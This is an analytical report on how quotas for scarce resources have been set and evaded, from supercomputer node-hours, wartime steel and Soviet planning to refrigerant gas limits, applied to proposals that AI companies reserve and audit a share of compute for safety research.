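Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that this rule is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. It would stop a company from passing off most product development as safety research. But it would also give no credit for useful work that improves both, so a company with a quota to fill might do less of that work.

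### Node-hours on government supercomputers

The Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. The INCITE programme allocates a large part of the time on these computers to researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories.

The quotas are measured in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node, one of the connected computers that make up the machine, for one hour. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes, so it could supply at least 79 million node-hours a year if it were never out of service. A job that reserves 500 nodes for 12 hours counts as 6,000 node-hours, even if the program leaves half of the processors idle.

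Applicants describe their scientific problem, list the runs they plan and estimate the node-hours for each. They also submit test results showing that their software runs efficiently on many nodes. Outside scientists judge the merit of the research, and laboratory staff check whether the software is ready. A successful project gets an account with a fixed number of node-hours for the year, and the scheduling system deducts the node-hours each job uses. The programme publishes the name and size of every award.

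This system still depends on applicants' own estimates, which they have a reason to inflate because they do not pay for the time. If a group needs 700,000 node-hours and expects reviewers to cut every request by 30 percent, it will ask for a million, because a request for 700,000 may get it only 490,000. Soviet factory managers padded their requests for materials for much the same reason.

The laboratories counter this by reviewing usage on set dates during the year. They can take back part of the unused time from projects that are far behind and give it to others. A group that asked for too much therefore risks losing the excess, but can protect it by wasting some.

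Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is allocated 600,000 node-hours, and that any project that has used less than 10 percent of its allocation by the first review loses 30 percent of its unused time. The project has used only 30,000 node-hours, or 5 percent, because its software was late. It would lose 171,000 and have 399,000 left. If it ran another 30,000 node-hours of unnecessary jobs before the review, it would reach 10 percent and keep the remaining 540,000. Staff can reduce the temptation to run such jobs by asking why a project is late before they take away any hours, which is a good reason to leave them some discretion.

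A similar rush can occur at the end of the allocation year, when unused time generally expires and projects that saved their runs for the last weeks compete for the same nodes. INCITE's year ends in December, and that of the department's second large programme for these machines, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, ends in June, so the two rushes do not coincide. Projects that have used up their time can often continue at low priority, which gives them less reason to request much more time than they expect to need.

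The laboratories publish annual assessments of how much time each programme used. High usage is only limited evidence that the quotas work well, because a team that used 95 percent of its award may have estimated its needs accurately or may have run unnecessary jobs in December to use up the surplus. The dates and purposes of individual jobs would help distinguish these cases.

OpenAI could have expressed its pledge in the same kind of unit. If it had held 10,000 GPUs in July 2023 (an invented figure), 20 percent of their running time over four years would be about 70 million GPU-hours. An auditor could have opened an account with that balance and recorded each withdrawal. But OpenAI should not have copied the laboratories' rule on taking back unused time, which is meant to keep an expensive machine busy. A safety reserve is supposed to guarantee that researchers can get compute when they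 need it, so a new team that starts slowly should be able to carry its unused hours forward.

### Measurements and proposals since 2025

No leading AI company appears to have promised a fixed share of its compute to safety research in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is a measurement Anthropic released in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, when it also proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they allocate compute. During one week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate.

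Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this figure has a stated denominator, though that denominator excludes the compute that serves customers. If research and development took half of the company's compute, the safety share of the total would be 3 percent. Anthropic also did not promise to keep the share at 6 percent, and a single week may not be typical.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics like this one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an early form of such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than the safety share. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An auditor of compute shares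 might face the same problem, since a list of projects and their sizes would interest competitors.

Several proposals would set binding shares of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Under a proposal in a LessWrong post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, companies would have to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety once models reached 205 points on a capability index where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from the cost of safety measures at nuclear plants, which is a weak guide to how much compute alignment research needs.

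Gan built an economic model of how a company should divide compute among customers, safety research and capability research. In one baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they support spending a safety quota early, because research that arrives after a dangerous model cannot make that model safer. Gan also found that a company loses little by committing to a constant share in advance, unless safety work also advances capability, which some of it clearly does.

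Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed plan for checking a company's shares of compute. The company would log the GPU-hours of every job, convert them to a common unit, and classify each job. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. They warn that staff could misclassify work, or leave out computing done elsewhere, without intending to deceive.

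They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent of a company's total compute, even if the company tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough for their main purpose, which is to verify a large cut in capabilities research, from about two thirds of compute to a fifth in their example. But in their example of a company that has not slowed down, research without significant effects on capabilities takes only 4 percent of compute. With a 6 percent error, an auditor could not tell whether such a company had doubled its safety research or stopped it.

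## Steel, copper and aluminium allocation in wartime America and the Soviet Union

Long before laboratories shared out supercomputer time by asking users how much they needed, governments tried the same method with scarce materials. The United States rationed steel, copper and aluminium this way in the Second World War, after two other methods had failed. The Soviet Union distributed most industrial materials this way for about sixty years. American agencies and Soviet factories both asked for too much, but the problem was much worse in the Soviet Union, where a factory's supplies, output target and bonuses all depended on figures it provided itself.

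### Priority ratings and why they inflated

From the summer of 1940, American officials gave important military orders a priority rating. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first, even if other customers had ordered earlier. At first the ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the wartime government.

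A priority rating gave an order a place in the queue but did not limit how much buyers could order. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a month, and three shipyards each order 60 tons with the top rating. The orders total 180 tons and have equal priority, so the mill has to decide which shipyards get less than they ordered, even though the ratings were meant to settle that.

Officials had an incentive to give out top ratings, because an official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one was late (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996). Contractors could apply their rating to any materials they thought they needed for the job, so top ratings spread to their suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA. Each new grade stopped helping once officials had moved enough contracts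 into it.

The problem grew after the United States entered the war. In the first half of 1942, military and other purchasing agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the economy had produced in any previous year. Merchant shipbuilding used steel that the Navy needed, and the Navy used aluminium needed for aircraft. Some locomotive plants switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more.

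President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. The Board divided the main metals among the agencies every quarter, but the officials who issued priority ratings did not keep within those amounts, and the ratings had no expiry date. People in government began to call a rating a "hunting license". Ratings work better when they cover only a small part of demand. GAO found that ratings under the Defense Production Act still gave defence contractors some protection in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974.

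### The Production Requirements Plan

In June 1942 the War Production Board made the Production Requirements Plan compulsory for the metal industries. Each plant reported its products, orders, metal stocks and expected needs. The Board added up the needs, compared them with the national supply and told each plant how much of each metal it could buy that quarter. If the Board had to cut a plant's copper, it could also cut the steel the plant could no longer use.

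*Defensive War* puts the number of plants covered at about 30,000, starting in the third quarter of 1942. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, instead mentions 10,000 of the larger contractors, starting in October. On either count, Washington officials had to make tens of thousands of separate decisions every quarter.

Critics pointed out that a maker of bolts or valves seldom knew which weapons its products would end up in, so it could not say how urgent its needs were. The Board also based its allotments on orders already placed, which made it hard to fit in new contracts. A plant that failed to file its forms could have to close, even if it made an essential part for a bombsight. The Army's objections may have been partly self-interested, because the plan would have replaced the ratings that the military controlled.

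The plan's one clear success was revealing large excess stocks of metal. But the Board did not have enough staff to run it, and some of the Board's own officials opposed it. Time magazine wrote that the plan had been strangled by its own red tape. In November 1942, five months after making the plan compulsory, the Board announced a replacement.

### The Controlled Materials Plan step by step

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board that September, designed the Controlled Materials Plan with help from British advisers. It started partially in April 1943 and fully in July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and worked as follows:

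1. Each main contractor drew up a bill of materials for its product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required this to show the weight of metal needed, including scrap and rejected parts. If asked, the contractor also had to state how many months before completion it needed the metal.
2. Government departments called "claimant agencies" used these bills to calculate how much metal their programmes needed, and sent the totals to the Board.
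3. The Board compared the totals with expected supply and gave each agency a tonnage of each metal.
4. Each agency cut its programme to fit and divided its tonnage among its main contractors. Every share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
5. Contractors passed part of their tonnage on to their suppliers along with their orders, and the suppliers did the same with theirs.
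6. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported their shipments to the Board.

There were seven claimant agencies at first, including the Army, the Navy and an office that represented civilian users. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Manufacturers with many different customers, such as makers of generators and kitchenware, got their metal from the Board's own industry branches.

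As an invented example, suppose the mills can supply 10,000 tons of steel in a quarter and there are three agencies.

| Agency | Tons requested | Tons allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Navy | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| Civilian supply | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The Army wants 200 tanks, each needing 30 tons of steel, but it receives only 4,800 tons, enough for 160. It reduces its order and gives the tank maker an allotment number for the 4,800 tons. The tank maker uses 3,300 tons of the allotment itself and passes 900 to a turret maker and 600 to a track maker. The track maker uses 400 tons and passes 200 to a pin supplier. The four companies' orders to the mills add up to 4,800 tons, exactly what the Army received. Under the rating system, each company could have ordered as much as it thought it needed.

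In practice, agencies could hand out up to 105 percent of their monthly allotment, to push the mills to produce more, according to the Office of War Information's official bulletin, *Victory* (1942). They could also promise contractors up to 80 percent of the current allotment for the next quarter, 60 percent for the one after and 40 percent after that. This let a shipyard plan ahead while the Board could still change later allotments. A mill that received more orders than it could fill had to refuse the excess and inform the Board.

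### Why three metals could steer the rest

Almost every weapon, vehicle and machine contained steel, copper or aluminium, in fairly fixed proportions to its other parts. For example, an army with steel for 160 tanks has no reason to buy engines, rubber and paint for 200. Cutting its steel therefore also cuts its demand for unrationed materials and labour. *Full Tide of War* compares the three metals to a rudder for the whole economy.

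The metals were also easier to control than the finished goods, because tens of thousands of firms did war work but their metal came from far fewer mills. Until the war, one company, Alcoa, had made all of America's new aluminium.

The method worked less well when parts were scarcer than metal. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed for a quarter but too few valves or motors. The Board therefore also had to schedule the production and delivery of critical parts, under Charles Wilson of General Electric.

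### Overstated needs and unused allotments

The agencies consistently asked for more metal than was available. Landon-Lane and Rockoff took the figures for the last quarter of 1943 from the Board's reports.

| Metal | Expected supply | Requested | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
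| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Requests for carbon steel exceeded supply by 27 percent. Some of the excess was real demand from programmes that were too large, but agencies also inflated their requests because they expected the Board to cut them. The last column suggests that agencies did not need everything they received, since they passed on only about 95 percent of their carbon steel and 91 percent of their copper. Officials called this "allotment attrition" and at first found it surprising and possibly alarming.

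An official history of the Army, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite, gives four reasons why allotments went unused: overstated needs, later cuts in programmes, emergency reserves and metal from other sources. Only the reserves suggest a continuing shortage. If metal had been very scarce, agencies and contractors would hardly have left allotments unused.

Other evidence of padding is more direct. Before the plan, the Board's reviewers had found supply officers rushing to finish equipment in 1942 that would sit in storage for two years. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. After the plan began, the office that distributed aluminium for aircraft overstated its need for certain shapes. The Board gave the office less than it had asked for, without a matching cut in planned aircraft production. Bringing the office's stated needs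 into line with production took two quarters.

Evidence of a black market in the three metals is much thinner. Landon-Lane and Rockoff mention bribery of suppliers as one of the costs that rationing was expected to reduce, but they don't estimate how common it was. Illegal trade in rationed consumer goods such as meat and petrol is better documented. Few firms would have risked a year in prison to get allotment numbers illegally when other firms were leaving theirs unused.

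### Whether the plan caused the production boom

American munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. In an influential 1951 book, the journalist Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with this increase, and many historians followed him.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that monthly figures rule this out. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. In their statistical tests, growth sped up in most categories in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no general acceleration when the plan took effect. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then fell because the government was ordering less. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the boom to a gold rush, in which firms and workers responded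 to high profits and wages, and new factories took time to build.

The paper also considers whether firms adjusted between the announcement in November 1942 and the strict rationing due eight months later. It describes this as unlikely, because the Board had little credibility by then, and a firm that expected strict rationing had a reason to hoard.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the plan produced the boom. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the plan served its purpose, which was to keep programmes in balance so that ships, engines and guns were ready at the same time. An index that adds up the value of all munitions cannot show whether the right ones arrived when the armed forces needed them.

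But the most important step toward balance came before the plan, when the Army cut its supply programme for 1942. The programme stood at $62 billion in February. By November, under pressure from the Board, the Army had reduced it to $31 billion, close to what industry actually delivered. Without such cuts, no method of distributing metal could have satisfied the agencies.

### Design and favourable conditions

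The plan succeeded partly because its design capped the total, which the ratings had not done. It also made the agencies responsible for their own choices, since an admiral who wasted steel on one ship had less for the next, and it left the details to people who knew them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call it a retreat from central planning because the Production Requirements Plan had covered many more materials and made Washington decide for each plant.

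The plan also had advantages that a peacetime quota is unlikely to have. The public accepted severe sacrifices. In November 1942 the head of civilian supply announced that consumer durables and housing together would get only 1.5 percent of the steel, according to the Office of War Information. The government was both the main buyer and the rationing authority, so it could check whether the tanks were delivered. The small number of mills made shipments easy to track.

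The plan lasted only until the end of the war, ten quarters by the count in *Full Tide of War*, while Soviet allocation had no end date. American agencies therefore had little time to make a habit of padding their requests, and contractors did not expect their wartime results to determine their allotments for the next twenty years.

### Padding and hoarding in the Soviet Union

Gosplan (the Soviet state planning committee) and the industrial ministries also compared requests for steel, copper and many other goods with expected supply each year, then set allotments. They set each factory's output target as well, and the director's bonus depended largely on meeting it. Directors therefore wanted plentiful materials and easy targets, and the planners relied on the factories for much of the information they used to set allotments and targets.

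In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner reported that Soviet managers routinely asked for more material than they needed and understated what their factories could produce. They called the resulting safety margin *strakhovka*, or insurance. Berliner based his account largely on interviews with Soviet managers and engineers who had left the country.

Padding feeds on itself. Like an applicant for supercomputer time, a manager who expects a cut asks for more:

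request = need ÷ (1 − expected cut)

A factory manager who needs 100 tons and expects a 20 percent cut will request 125 tons. If the planners notice the padding and start cutting requests by 40 percent, the manager has to ask for 167 tons, and an honest manager who asks for 100 gets only 60. The planners cannot exempt honest requests from the cut because they have no easy way to recognise them.

Managers also hoarded steel. They kept spare stock because a late delivery could cost the whole factory its monthly bonus, and because they could trade the steel for something the factory lacked. But each hoard left less for other factories, which made deliveries less reliable and gave every factory more reason to hoard.

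Soviet factories used agents called *tolkachi*, or pushers, to get the supplies the plan had promised them. These agents travelled to suppliers and ministries to hurry deliveries and arrange swaps. They relied on *blat*, the exchange of personal favours, and sometimes on bribes. The authorities disapproved in public but often tolerated them, because their deals helped factories meet their targets. The *tolkachi* corrected some of the planners' mistakes, but they also moved steel to the factories with the best connections rather than those with the greatest need.

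Berliner's witnesses had left the Soviet Union, so they may have been unusually critical of it. Their experience came mostly from the years before and during the war. Soviet newspapers, which Berliner also used, published many similar complaints, so his witnesses are unlikely to have invented the practices, though the complaints don't show how common each one was.

### Targets that rise after good results

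Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output. A factory that did well could therefore expect a harder target. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In its simplest form, the rule is

next target = current target + λ × (output − current target)

where λ (lambda) is the share of any surplus that planners add to the target. If the target is 100 tons, the factory makes 110 and λ is 0.5, the next target is 105.

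Suppose the manager earns a bonus of 100 roubles for every ton above the target and loses the same amount for every ton below it. One extra ton this year earns 100 roubles, but it also raises next year's target by half a ton, the following year's by a quarter, the year after that by an eighth, and so on. These increases add up to one ton, so the manager eventually loses the 100 roubles and benefits only from having had the money sooner.

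If r is the yearly rate at which the manager discounts future income, the extra ton is worth

bonus × r ÷ (r + λ)

With r at 10 percent and λ at 0.5, that is about 17 roubles, compared with the full 100 if the target never changed. A manager facing the moving target will therefore produce much less than the factory can, unless extra output takes hardly any effort.

The effect depends on how long the manager expects to stay. A manager who will move to another factory next year can take the full bonus and leave the higher target to a successor. Planners use the ratchet because past output is their best evidence of what a factory can make. They could preserve more of the manager's incentive to raise output by fixing targets for several years at a time, but the targets would then be less accurate.

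Basing a steel quota on past use gives the manager a reason to waste steel, much as a supercomputer project can protect its allocation by running unnecessary jobs.

### False output reports

A Soviet manager who could not meet a target could report having met it. Russians called this practice *pripiski*, or additions. A factory could invent output or count unfinished goods as finished. The economic historian Mark Harrison studied such cases in *Forging Success* (2011), using Soviet archives on accounting fraud between 1943 and 1962.

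A factory that counts goods before finishing them has to make up the shortfall later. Suppose its target is 100 machines a month, and in March it finishes 97 but reports 100. In April it must make 103 machines, the missing three plus that month's 100, to meet its target without false reporting. If it makes only 100, it must report three unfinished machines again. If production falls short every month, the number of unfinished machines it reports keeps growing.

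Harrison found that these frauds commonly involved several people. An accountant, a warehouse manager or a customer could expose a director who acted alone. He also found that the authorities had trouble committing to punishment, and that political connections helped offenders get lenient treatment. A regional party leader whose own success depended on the factory's figures had little reason to want them corrected. The archives contain only cases that investigators discovered, so they cannot show how much of Soviet output was fictitious.

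Customers were a weak check as well. Because supplies were always short, a factory that complained about a late or faulty delivery could lose its supplier and might find nothing better elsewhere. The Soviet armed forces were better able to check their suppliers because they kept their own inspectors in arms factories. The American agencies had a similar advantage because they took delivery of the weapons their contractors claimed to have made.

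### Asking users how much they need

The U.S. Naval Institute acknowledged during the war that nobody had yet devised a way to find out how much material was really needed. An authority could ask the agencies, but they had a reason to exaggerate. It could check producers' order books, but these included orders that buyers had placed just in case. It could also question every company that used the material, but a survey of that kind had overwhelmed the Production Requirements Plan.

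The American experience indicates that an authority can use exaggerated requests if it does not promise to meet them. The Board allotted only about 85 percent of the carbon steel that agencies asked for, and still gave them more than they passed on. The Board could also check requests against the bill of materials. If the bill listed 30 tons of steel per tank, an agency that asked for 8,000 tons for 200 tanks would have had to explain why it needed 40 tons for each.

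The Soviet system penalized honest reporting year after year. A factory that reported its true needs got too little material, and one that revealed its true capacity got a higher target. Better forms would not have solved this, because planners used the same reports to set both the factory's supplies and its managers' rewards. They would have had to separate those uses or find independent evidence of what the factory needed.

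For AI training, the 6ND formula could serve as a bill of materials. A company that wanted to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on the same amount of data would need about 26 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. If it asked for 50 million, an official could reasonably ask what the other 24 million were for. The company might answer that it needed them for experiments. The method would fail in that case, because nobody can write a bill of materials for research whose results will determine the next step.

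## Production quotas for refrigerant gases

Regulators cut the quotas for refrigerant gases every few years so that users switch to alternatives, whereas the wartime metal quotas divided a supply that governments were trying to increase. Since 1989 the Montreal Protocol has limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced them in most uses but are strong greenhouse gases, and the European Union has capped their sale since 2015. Traders evaded both limits by relabelling gas, smuggling it and registering extra companies.

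### How the Montreal Protocol counts gas

The Protocol limits two quantities that each government calculates every year. The UN Environment Programme publishes the definitions in UNEP's *Article 1*:

Production = gas produced − gas destroyed − gas used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is gas that a factory converts entirely into another chemical. The original 1987 wording, also published by UNEP, subtracted only destroyed gas from production, not feedstock. Recycled gas does not count as production, and member countries later agreed to leave used gas out of the import and export figures too. Governments multiply each tonnage by the gas's power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

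Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of a CFC, uses 1,000 as feedstock, imports 2,000 and exports 3,000. Its counted production is 9,000 tonnes and its counted consumption is 8,000. If one importer falsely describes 500 tonnes as recycled, counted consumption falls to 7,500. If another importer also declares that a separate 500 tonnes are passing through to a third country, it falls further to 7,000, even if both importers sell all their gas domestically.

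The exemptions are reasonable, since recycling creates no new gas and most feedstock never reaches the air. But new and recycled CFC-12 are the same chemical, so a customs officer who tests a cylinder may not be able to tell which it contains.

Industrialised countries froze CFC production and consumption in 1989, cut them by 75 percent in 1994 and ended them in 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries froze theirs in 1999, cut them by half in 2005 and by 85 percent in 2007, and had to stop in 2010. For 14 years, therefore, factories in developing countries could lawfully make new CFCs that buyers in industrialised countries could no longer lawfully import.

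### New CFCs sold as recycled

Car air conditioners and refrigerators built for CFCs still needed refilling after the ban, and Russia could supply the gas. British industry sources told The Independent that Russian factories could make at least 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than the country needed.

In the United States, a rising tax on CFCs added to the profit from smuggling. By 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder. According to Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy*, smugglers labelled new CFC-12 as recycled, or diverted it to American buyers while claiming to ship it abroad. A court convicted one trader of filing 34 false customs documents to make his gas appear to have been exported.

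The EU banned production a year earlier than the treaty required. The Independent reported that the trade had expected prices to rise sharply, but that they stayed flat or rose only slowly, which suggested that somebody was still supplying new gas.

According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, the German company Taifun arranged the import of 800 tonnes of CFC-12 and halon-1301 from China. The EIA says Taifun got the gas through customs under the name of R-227, a legal substitute, then made it saleable by telling customers that it was recycled material from German military stockpiles. Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* describes what appears to be the same case, but puts the imports at more than 1,000 tonnes, of which investigators seized 150 at Rotterdam.

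Estimates of the total trade vary widely:

| Source | Estimate | Area and period |
|---|---|---|
| Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* | 8,000 tonnes, then 6,500 | Europe, 1995 and 1996 |
| Industry analysts cited by EIA | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year | Europe, mid-1990s |
| Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* | 20,000 tonnes a year | World, mid-1990s |
| EFCTC's *A brief history of illegal trade in ODSs and HFCs* | Up to 38,000 tonnes a year | World, mid-1990s |

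EFCTC is a trade group of European fluorocarbon producers, which lost sales to smugglers. None of these figures is a direct measurement. The lower European figures are the difference between two estimates of the market, so a modest error in either estimate could change them substantially.

American prosecutors responded first. EIA counts prison sentences totalling 76 years and seizures of 900 tonnes. Officials told the Minnesota Daily that smugglers then moved from Florida to the Mexican border. The Netherlands banned all CFC imports after January 1995 because its officials could not reliably distinguish new gas from recycled. This removed the chance to pass off new gas as recycled, but it also stopped honest trade in recycled gas.

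The member countries agreed on a licensing system for imports and exports only in 1997, a decade after signing the treaty. Licences let authorities in the exporting and importing countries compare records. The illegal trade also moved to poorer countries as their limits began. Saoshiro reports in *Black market CFCs move South* that it grew in South Asia from 1999.

### Europe's HFC quotas and the newcomers

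The EU measures HFC quotas in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, meaning the weight of the gas multiplied by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, has a factor of 1,430, so a 12-kilogram cylinder uses about 17 tonnes of quota.

From 2015, established producers and importers received most of the quota, based on their past sales. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) reports that about 11 percent went into a reserve for companies that declared a need for it, including newcomers. The Commission divided the reserve equally among applicants and charged nothing. According to an earlier report, it had considered a fee or an auction, but legislators chose free allocation.

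In 2018 the total quota was about 100 million tonnes, so the reserve held about 11 million. Each applicant would have received 100,000 tonnes if there were 110 applicants, or 10,000 if there were 1,100. An owner who had registered ten of the 1,100 would still have received 100,000. The Commission found an average price premium of about €8 per tonne for 2015 to 2019, which made a 10,000-tonne share worth roughly €80,000 a year. At first, a company needed little more than a VAT number to register.

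The number of quota holders grew more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, and European Commission officials found letterbox companies and several firms at the same address. In 2019 the Commission tightened registration and began checking whether applicants shared an ultimate owner. The number of holders in 2021 was a third lower than in 2019 and 2020. Even so, Refindustry counted 1,386 companies in the Commission's allocation decision for 2021, and in 2022 the Commission still expected the number to stay around 2,000 without further reform.

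The new companies also weakened enforcement. Only companies that reported at least 10,000 tonnes needed an independent audit, and by 2019 the typical share from the reserve had fallen below that. In 2021, 78 percent of quota holders were exempt from the audit, though they reported only 12.6 percent of the gas. A company that exceeded its quota lost twice the excess from later allocations, which was a serious penalty for a chemical company but not for a letterbox firm that its owner could abandon.

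Recalculating the quotas every three years prolonged the problem. Newcomers that sold gas built up a sales record, which then let them claim quota as established companies.

Importers also split their imports among companies to use an exemption for those importing less than 100 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, which resembled the later exemption for small chip orders. *Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation* (2020), by ECOS, an environmental group that works on product standards, reports that one Chinese consortium set up hundreds of shell companies in Europe to use the exemption. But 100 tonnes of CO2 equivalent is 70 kilograms of HFC-134a, or about six cylinders. Together, 500 companies could lawfully have imported no more than 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 0.05 percent of the 2018 quota. The scheme could have mattered much only if the companies imported repeatedly and nobody added up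 the shipments.

### How much HFC was smuggled

When the legal supply of HFCs in Europe fell by more than a third in 2018, prices of the most heavily restricted ones reached 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. Smugglers could buy the gases at world prices and sell them in Europe without a quota.

The published estimates come from organisations with an interest in the result. EIA, which campaigns for stricter rules, calculated from customs data that traders illegally sold HFCs equivalent to up to 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018, more than 16 percent of the quota. EFCTC, whose members sell legal HFCs, inferred a figure of 15 million tonnes from rising exports to countries bordering the EU. It published this estimate in *The biggest black market you've never heard of* (2020), alongside work by the consultancy Oxera. *F-Gas Regulation Revision*, from a market-research firm that works with makers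 of natural refrigerants, compared 119 million tonnes of imports in 2018 with the 111.8 million that companies had reported. It described the gap as more than 7 percent, but the gap between those figures is about 6 percent.

Large chemical producers have claimed that illegal gas could equal 30 percent of the quota. The Commission objects that this estimate treats every mismatch in trade statistics as smuggling and assumes that all unexplained imports into neighbouring countries end up in the EU. It also found that European import statistics matched companies' reports very well. If so, the larger discrepancy is between Chinese export records and European import records. Smuggling could explain it, but so could goods changing destination on the way.

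The evidence that smuggling happened is stronger than the evidence of its scale. Bulgarian officials seized almost 13 tonnes of gas smuggled from Turkey in January 2020, and the EU's anti-fraud office investigated several schemes. Some traders declared gas as in transit and then sold it inside the EU. Penalties varied so much between countries that smugglers could choose an entry point where the fine was smaller than the profit.

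### The 2024 reform

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) replaced the 2014 law. It changed the quota system in several ways:

- Newcomers must have three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment such as refrigerators and air conditioners.
- The Commission treats companies with the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls or profits from them, as one company.
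- Companies pay €3 for each tonne of CO2 equivalent they are allocated, as Climalife's *Regulation* (2026) explains.
- Importers of bulk HFCs must report any amount, and quota holders that sold nothing must report that too, according to Öko-Recherche (2025), a consultancy that monitors the market.

The ownership rule deals with splitting most directly, because an owner who registers ten companies no longer gets ten shares. An owner could still use relatives or nominees, but they would also need the required experience.

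The fee is a weaker deterrent. In late 2025, importers of filled equipment paid quota holders an average of €16.15 per tonne for permission to use their quota, according to *Price monitoring Q4 2025* (2026). At that price, a company that pays the €3 fee still gains about €13 per tonne. An auction would have captured more of this gain, but the Commission feared that a few rich buyers, possibly financed by foreign states, would acquire most of the market. Still, a speculator must now pay €30,000 in advance for a 10,000-tonne share that used to be free.

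The new law also made the cuts steeper. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *A Concise Guide to the EU F-Gas Regulation* (2026) puts the reduction at 94.8 percent between 2015 and 2030, and the quota reaches zero in 2050. Scarcer gas will probably sell for more, so smuggling could become more profitable even though shell companies are less useful.

### CFC-11 production found from the air

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010. Scientists then found evidence of new production without inspecting factories or customs records.

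Scientists estimated CFC-11 emissions from the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere. Suppose, in round numbers, that the air contains 5 million tonnes and that 2 percent, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it later falls by only 35,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 65,000 tonnes. CFC-11 kept declining after 2012, but more slowly than scientists expected.

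Because the global total could not show where the gas came from, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations rose briefly whenever polluted air passed over, and these peaks grew after 2012. The researchers traced the air back to its source with weather models and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

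Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from the large parts of the world that have no suitable station. Measurements in North America, Europe and Australia were consistent with falling emissions nearby.

The measurements also left the amount of new production uncertain. Insulating foam made with CFC-11 releases the gas over decades. Leaks from foam made before the ban could hardly explain such a sudden regional increase, so researchers thought new production was likely. Some of the new gas was probably still trapped in buildings. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that EIA and The New York Times had reported CFC-11 use by Chinese foam makers, and that Chinese authorities had closed some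 illegal factories. The atmospheric study could not identify the industry responsible.

The same two stations recorded the fall in emissions. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates emissions of 5,000 tonnes (±1,000) in 2019, compared with about 7,200 a year before 2013. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement helped, though it does not show which mattered more.

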